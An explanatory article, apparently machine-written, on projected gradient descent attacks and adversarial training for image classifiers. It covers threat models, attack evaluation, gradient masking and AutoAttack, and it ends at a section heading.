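# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and how perturbing inputs differs from perturbing weights

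## Adversarial examples and the two things a loss depends on

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for a small change to each input that makes the network fail, and the network then trains on the changed input with its correct label. The usual search algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in directions that increase the network's error. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same ideas now appear in work on language models.

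Another family of methods shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and trains the network to perform well despite the shift. Both families can use a gradient to find a damaging change and then train against it. However, a change to the weights affects how the network processes every image rather than just one, and researchers perturb weights and images for different reasons.

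### One loss, two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that the layers multiply their inputs by.

Training uses a loss, $L(w, x, y)$, to measure how wrong the network is on a given example, where $w$ is the weights, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

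A gradient is a list of slopes. It has one entry for each number under consideration, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that number goes up slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w, x, y),$$

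where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Repeated over many batches, this lowers the loss.

The loss depends on both the weights and the input $x$, but ordinary training changes only the weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing each pixel value. An attacker can increase the loss by changing the pixels in the direction of this gradient.

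Logistic regression, a one-layer model with two classes labelled +1 and −1, shows the relation between the two gradients at its simplest. Its loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, with $b$ a constant. Write $s$ for the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. Then

$$\nabla_w L = -y\,s\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x L = -y\,s\,w.$$

The weight gradient is a multiple of the input, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, can still produce both gradients in a single pass. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this to make adversarial training faster, by updating the weights and the changes to the images together on each pass.

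Most experiments in this field train a ResNet or a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) proposed ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) introduced WideResNets, which are ResNets with fewer but much wider layers. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each ten times the original width, and 36.5 million weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so for a single image the weight gradient has almost 12,000 times as many entries as the input gradient.

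### Images that a small change breaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Shafahi and colleagues credit the discovery to two 2013 papers, by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the input gradient, kept only the sign of each entry, multiplied the signs by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph. This change corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

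Goodfellow and colleagues argue that so small a change matters because many tiny changes add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ over $n$ input values, and an attacker may move each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of pixels in an image, even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$.

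Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because its contributions mostly cancel. In a weighted sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where every weight has magnitude $m$, moving each value up or down at random by $\epsilon$ typically shifts the sum by about $55\,\epsilon m$, since 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can shift it by $3{,}072\,\epsilon m$. Training on random noise also protects a network far less than training on adversarial examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with random noise and another on a mixture of clean images and adversarial examples. The noise-trained network misclassified 86.2% of new adversarial examples and the adversarially trained network 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a network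 trained with neither.

### What the attacker may do

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

Attacks on image classifiers usually aim to cause a wrong label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, gives the standard definition. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if it belongs to a set of allowed perturbations and the network's top-scoring class for $x + \delta$ is not $y$. Test designers have to keep this set small enough that $y$ is still the correct label of $x + \delta$ for every allowed $\delta$. Otherwise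 an attacker could succeed by turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

The allowed set normally contains every perturbation up to a certain size, and the size depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size that the threat model allows.

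On CIFAR-10 the standard L∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight of the original levels, or about 3% of the range. A value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108, and all 3,072 values in an image may change at once. (Some papers keep the original scale and write $\epsilon = 8$ for the same budget.) The standard L2 budget is 0.5. It allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids, but an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only a little over two levels, not eight. Each budget therefore allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

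These budgets are conventions, and they have critics. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on small images like CIFAR-10's do not generalise well to higher resolutions. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and an attacker who shifts an image's colours or distorts its geometry can easily fall outside the budget. It seems best to treat 8/255 as a shared standard for comparing defences, and as a much weaker guide to how any of them would fare against a real adversary.

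An attack's strength also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and must either query the network and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network, which may also fool the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports the difference for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 50.0% under a white-box attack of seven PGD steps. When the same attack was run on an independently trained copy and the resulting images were given to the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. Evaluations of defences therefore generally assume white-box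 access, because a defence that works only while its weights are secret is much weaker.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and the perturbation budget are specified.

Strictly, an image is robust only if no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. Nobody can check that exactly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the number of robust images, because a stronger attack might break some that a weaker one did not. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues'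 network fell from 50.0% against seven PGD steps to 45.8% against twenty.

Weak attacks have made many defences look stronger than they were in this way. Shafahi and colleagues report that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke a series of supposedly robust defences, and that adversarial training was among the few they did not break. To make results comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and the fourth is a black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed.

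An ordinary network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained a WideResNet normally on CIFAR-10 and got 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. On the same test, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% against the attack.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy has improved since, but it remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget, which date from 2018 to 2024. Their mean clean accuracy was 87.49%, and their mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. Their clean accuracy was on average about 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust model on the list reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

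The generalisation gap is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. A network that classifies all of its training images and 95% of its test images correctly has a gap of five percentage points. Ordinarily, both accuracies are measured without an attacker.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Researchers who perturb something during training may have any of three goals. One is resistance to changed inputs, which is the goal of adversarial training, and robust accuracy measures it.

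Another goal is better performance on new, unaltered data. Methods with this goal usually perturb the weights. They are based on an old hypothesis that a network generalises better when its loss is flat, meaning that the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little. The best-known is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which first moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network at those shifted weights.

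The remaining goal is tolerance of weight changes for its own sake. It matters for analog chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a physical device. Circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift all shift the stored values, so the network on the chip always differs slightly from the trained one. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, call this problem "closely related but distinct" from the search for flat solutions that generalise.

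Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at another. Jacobson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and added random noise to the weights during training. Trained without noise, the network scored 79.31% on clean images, but its accuracy dropped to 47.09% when they added noise of strength 0.07 (measured relative to the largest weights) to its weights. Training with noise of strength 0.08 raised accuracy under that weight noise to 61.36% but lowered clean accuracy to 77.05%. At each noise level they tested, accuracy was highest when the training noise was somewhat stronger than the test noise, whereas clean accuracy was highest with no training noise.

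Resistance to changed inputs is also inconsistently related to performance on new data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early MNIST experiments, adversarial training reduced the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, at the perturbation budgets now in use, it lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points. The ordinary WideResNet does very well on new data, with 95% clean accuracy, but has no robust accuracy.

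In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some simplifying conditions, a form of flatness in a network's weights limits how fast the loss can rise close to a given input. This guarantee holds only near the input, so flat weights do not ensure robustness. Farther away, they found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confident and wrong.

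## How a projected gradient descent attack works

An attacker with access to the weights has an optimisation problem to solve. The weights $w$ and the correct label $y$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker wants the model to predict a wrong label, but the predicted label stays the same until it suddenly switches, so it gives no useful gradient. The loss changes gradually, so the attacker follows its gradient instead. No formula gives the best $\delta$ for a deep network, so PGD solves a simpler problem that does have one, takes a small step based on the solution, and repeats from the new point.

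### The best single step

Very close to $x$, the loss is almost linear. Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(w, x, y)$. Then

$$L(w, x+\delta, y) \approx L(w, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

and the attacker needs to make the sum as large as possible.

Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, regardless of the other entries. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, so $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. This raises the linear estimate by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

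Under an L2 budget, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and equals it only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best step is therefore $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$, which moves each pixel in proportion to its own gradient.

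Goodfellow and colleagues named the L∞ version the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient and takes one step of the full size $\epsilon$. They used it to make a classifier label the panda image a gibbon. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

Consider a logistic regression model with two inputs, weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = 0$, attacked at $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ with label $y = +1$ and perturbation limit $\epsilon = 0.1$. The margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the model classifies the input correctly whenever the margin is positive. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.474$. The model gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.378, so the input gradient is $-0.378 \times (2, -1) \approx (-0.755, 0.378)$, and its signs are $(-1, +1)$. FGSM moves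 the input to $(0.4, 0.6)$. The margin falls to $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ and the loss rises to about 0.598.

The linear estimate of the rise in loss was 0.113, but the true rise is 0.124 because the logistic loss curves upwards. FGSM still found the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss depends on the input only through the margin, and no allowed perturbation can lower the margin by more than $\epsilon(|2| + |-1|) = 0.3$. The model still classifies the perturbed input correctly, and the attacker would need a budget above 0.167 to change the prediction. An L2 budget of 0.1 would lower the margin by less, at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.22$.

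Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Their logistic regression model, which classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed by FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

### From one step to many

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the path from an image to its FGSM version into segments on which a deep network is exactly linear, and found significantly more segments in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The gradient at $x$ can therefore be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget, especially in the direction that matters to an attacker.

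The remedy is to take shorter steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with their "basic iterative method", which repeats FGSM with a small step size and clips the result back into the budget every time. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues is almost the same algorithm, except that it starts from a random point. It draws $\delta^{(0)}$ uniformly from the allowed box and then repeats, $K$ times,

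$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(w, x + \delta^{(k)}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The symbol $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For an L2 budget, projection scales $\delta$ down to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer, and the step uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign. Attack code also clips the pixels of $x + \delta$ to the range from 0 to 1, so the result is still a valid image.

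The word "descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss, $L$. The term comes from optimisation theory, where algorithms are usually written to minimise a function. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, and lowering $-L$ is the same as raising $L$.

The two-input model illustrates projection with $\alpha = 0.06$ and, for simplicity, a start at $\delta = (0, 0)$. The first step gives $\delta = (-0.06, 0.06)$, a margin of 0.32 and a loss of about 0.546. The second step would give $(-0.12, 0.12)$, which exceeds the budget of 0.1, so projection moves $\delta$ back to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, the corner of the box that FGSM reached in one step. Any further step leaves the box, and projection returns $\delta$ to the same corner.

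A random start doesn't change where this attack ends, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. From $\delta^{(0)} = (0.05, -0.08)$, for instance, it reaches the same corner after three steps. In a deep network the signs vary from point to point, so different starts can lead to different perturbations. A random start also helps when the gradient at the original image is uninformative. Many evaluations therefore run PGD several times from different starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

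On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight colour levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of two levels, with seven steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. A value that starts unperturbed can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. If the random start places it at one edge and it must reach the other, it needs eight, so the seven training steps can be too few. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

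### How good are the maxima?

PGD stops at a local maximum, a point where no small allowed move raises the loss, which may not be the highest point in the budget. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues chose five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each one until the loss levelled off. They did this on normally trained networks and on networks trained with PGD.

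The PGD runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. But the loss values were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, so one run did about as well as any other.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attacker will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. A first-order attacker uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attackers. They did not prove it, and they noted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist where gradient methods rarely reach them.

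The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. The 20-step attack reduced the network's accuracy to 45.8%. Croce and Hein (2020) lowered it to 44.75% with an improved version of PGD on the same loss, and to 44.04% with all four attacks in AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

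Restarts sometimes matter more than the concentrated losses would suggest. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports 57.4% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 images, and accuracy dropped to 52.9%. Some of that drop may come from the choice of images, since accuracy under AutoAttack was later measured at 54.92% on the full test set. The drop is still compatible with concentrated losses, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction for an image that is already close to being misclassified.

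The concentration also doesn't occur in every neural network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 10,000 restarts on an MNIST network with a different defence. For some images, only a few starts reached a high loss.

### Where PGD misleads

PGD can miss adversarial examples that lie within the budget, and the measured robust accuracy then comes out too high.

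The simplest reason an attack misses an adversarial example is that it searches too little. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They say attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. But an attack that has stopped improving may just be stuck. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often at a value well below what a better attack reaches.

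A badly chosen step size can make a network look much more robust than it is. Mosbach and colleagues studied logit squeezing, a defence that takes little compute and penalises a network for producing large logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities). On MNIST, with the standard budget of 0.3, the defended network kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD's default settings of 40 steps of size 0.01. With 200 steps of about 0.2, accuracy fell to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. An adversarially trained network went from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same changes. Logit squeezing had added almost no robustness, but had made the loss surface so uneven that PGD kept stopping at minor local maxima.

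PGD can also fail because of the loss function. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Multiplying the weights of the two-input model by 1,000 leaves every input's label unchanged, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the margin at $x$ is now 500, and the probability of the wrong class is about $7 \times 10^{-218}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so PGD never moves. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient, and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy left this network with 79.67% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack left it with 40.22%.

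All of this is related to gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences whose very design has this effect, and found three causes:

- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker can run the operation normally and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
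- Others add randomness, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- Others run such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables and avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

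They also listed five warning signs of masking: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one; a black-box attack does better than a white-box one; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss; a larger budget doesn't help the attacker; or an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images, which should be impossible, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Each sign shows that an attack is doing worse than it should be able to. Researchers have since treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence is sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some cases of masking show none of them.

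### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choices that evaluators were getting wrong. Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole box. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps, and so on), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far, which shifts the search from exploring the box to refining the result.

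AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on two losses. One is cross-entropy. The other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein devised to avoid saturation:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so an overconfident model's large logits cannot shrink the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, aiming at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

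The other two attacks are included because they fail in different circumstances. Square Attack, the black-box one, makes up to 5,000 random trials per image and never computes a gradient, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. An evaluator who used only one attack could have badly overestimated the robustness of some defences. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the DLR loss. For another, the attack that looks for the smallest perturbation never succeeded, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

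A stronger test can also change which of two methods looks better. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training that modify the loss. Both methods train a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES, robust accuracy | MART, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.33% | 58.56% |
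| PGD, 100 steps | 56.07% | 57.88% |
| PGD, 100 steps, loss based on logit differences | 54.20% | 54.58% |
| SPSA, a black-box attack | 61.10% | 58.90% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 51.10% |

MART leads by 2.2 points under 20-step PGD and trails by 2.0 under AutoAttack. Extra steps do little to reduce its lead, but switching from cross-entropy to a loss based on logit differences removes most of it, which suggests that much of the lead came from the attacker's loss function. The 53.08% for TRADES is identical to the figure that Croce and Hein published for the original TRADES network, so it may come from a different copy than the rest of the column. The black-box result does not depend on that figure, however, and supports the same conclusion.

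### Current practice

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbations that any of the attacks found, with 100% as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ norm, the two versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. The basic iterative method scored 94.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size.

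Cinà and colleagues also found that the choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet, under the L∞ norm, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss, so naming Auto-PGD alone doesn't fully describe a test.

Papers from 2026 generally still use both PGD and AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for the L∞ norm. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a small study of clothing images, uses a typical PGD test with a random start, three restarts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Durgule also recorded the loss at every step and found that the average curves were similar for two adversarially trained networks, even though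 their robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before an image's predicted label changed distinguished the two networks better.

Checks for gradient masking are now routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, compares PGD with 20 and 100 steps and confirms that Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. Popovic and colleagues' objection applies to these checks, because a defence can pass both and still mask its gradients.

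AutoAttack takes a lot of compute, so some researchers shorten it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Testing fewer images makes the result noisier, by about one percentage point either way for 2,500 images, while weakening the attack can only make the defence look more robust than it is.

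Croce and Hein present even the full AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators also design an attack for the particular defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best-known estimate from any attack, so readers can see when a later attack does better than AutoAttack.

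## Training on PGD examples, and why it became the baseline

PGD adversarial training runs the PGD attack on every batch of training images, using the network's current weights, and then trains the network on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues proposed it in 2017. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) still describes it as the standard for judging later proposals, because it has continued to withstand attacks designed to break it.

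### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the previous section, with a separate $\delta$ for each example. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, which began in the 1930s.

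If the inner maximum for an image is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so none of them can change the predicted label. But PGD may not find the true maximum, so a low loss on PGD examples is evidence of robustness, not proof.

The objective also covers older methods. For instance, training on FGSM examples amounts to solving the inner problem as if the loss were linear in the input.

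### The training loop and its cost

For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and draw a random starting perturbation within the budget for each image.
2. Take $K$ PGD steps on each perturbation.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights against that gradient, discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

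The attack has to target the network being trained. Mądry and colleagues point out that if a network is trained on adversarial examples generated from other, similar networks, a white-box attacker can still reliably find new ones. They also saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next pass through the data.

Each of the $K$ attack steps takes one forward-backward pass and the weight update takes another, so every update needs $K + 1$ passes, where ordinary training needs one. That is eight passes with the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used, and 11 with the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10.

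The slowdown is usually smaller, since an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step update takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Johnson and Rim found that one pass through MNIST with $K$ attack steps per update took about $5.4 + 2.65K$ seconds. Each attack step took about half as long as an ordinary update, so 40-step training took about 20 times as long as ordinary training.

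### Why the gradient at the perturbed image works

The weights affect the worst-case loss by determining both the loss at any given perturbation and which perturbation is worst. Step 3 of the loop treats $\delta$ as a constant, which leaves out the second effect.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. Write $\varphi(w) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one example. If the weight gradient of $L$ is continuous and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

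$$\nabla \varphi(w) = \nabla_w L(w, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at the worst perturbed input. A small change in the weights may also shift the worst perturbation $\delta^*$, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss, because $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss among the allowed perturbations.

The two-input logistic regression model from the previous section shows the theorem at work. It has weights $(2, -1)$, input $(0.5, 0.5)$, label $+1$ and budget 0.1. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by $0.1(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, so for weights near these the worst-case margin is

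$$0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 - 0.1w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2.$$

This is also the margin at the perturbed input $(0.4, 0.6)$, so the two gradients agree, at about $(-0.180, -0.270)$. The gradient at the clean input is about $(-0.189, -0.189)$. With a learning rate of 1 and the bias held at zero, an update on the perturbed input raises the worst-case margin from 0.20 to 0.43, compared with 0.39 for an update on the clean input.

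Deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions. Most contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and many contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window. Both create kinks in the loss, where the gradient changes abruptly. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the kinks have zero volume, so training will almost never land exactly on one.

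A more important issue is that PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region of the budget. The theorem applies to that region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to it. This argument doesn't show what happens to the loss elsewhere in the budget.

Ties are a further difficulty. Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, but the corollary fails when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. If two perturbations tie, an update based on the first might lower its loss at rate 1 while raising the second's at rate 2, so the maximum goes up. Exact ties should be rare, but near-ties probably aren't, since PGD runs from different starting points reached distinct maxima with almost the same loss.

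So the case for the method rests mostly on experiment. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily throughout training.

### The results of 2017

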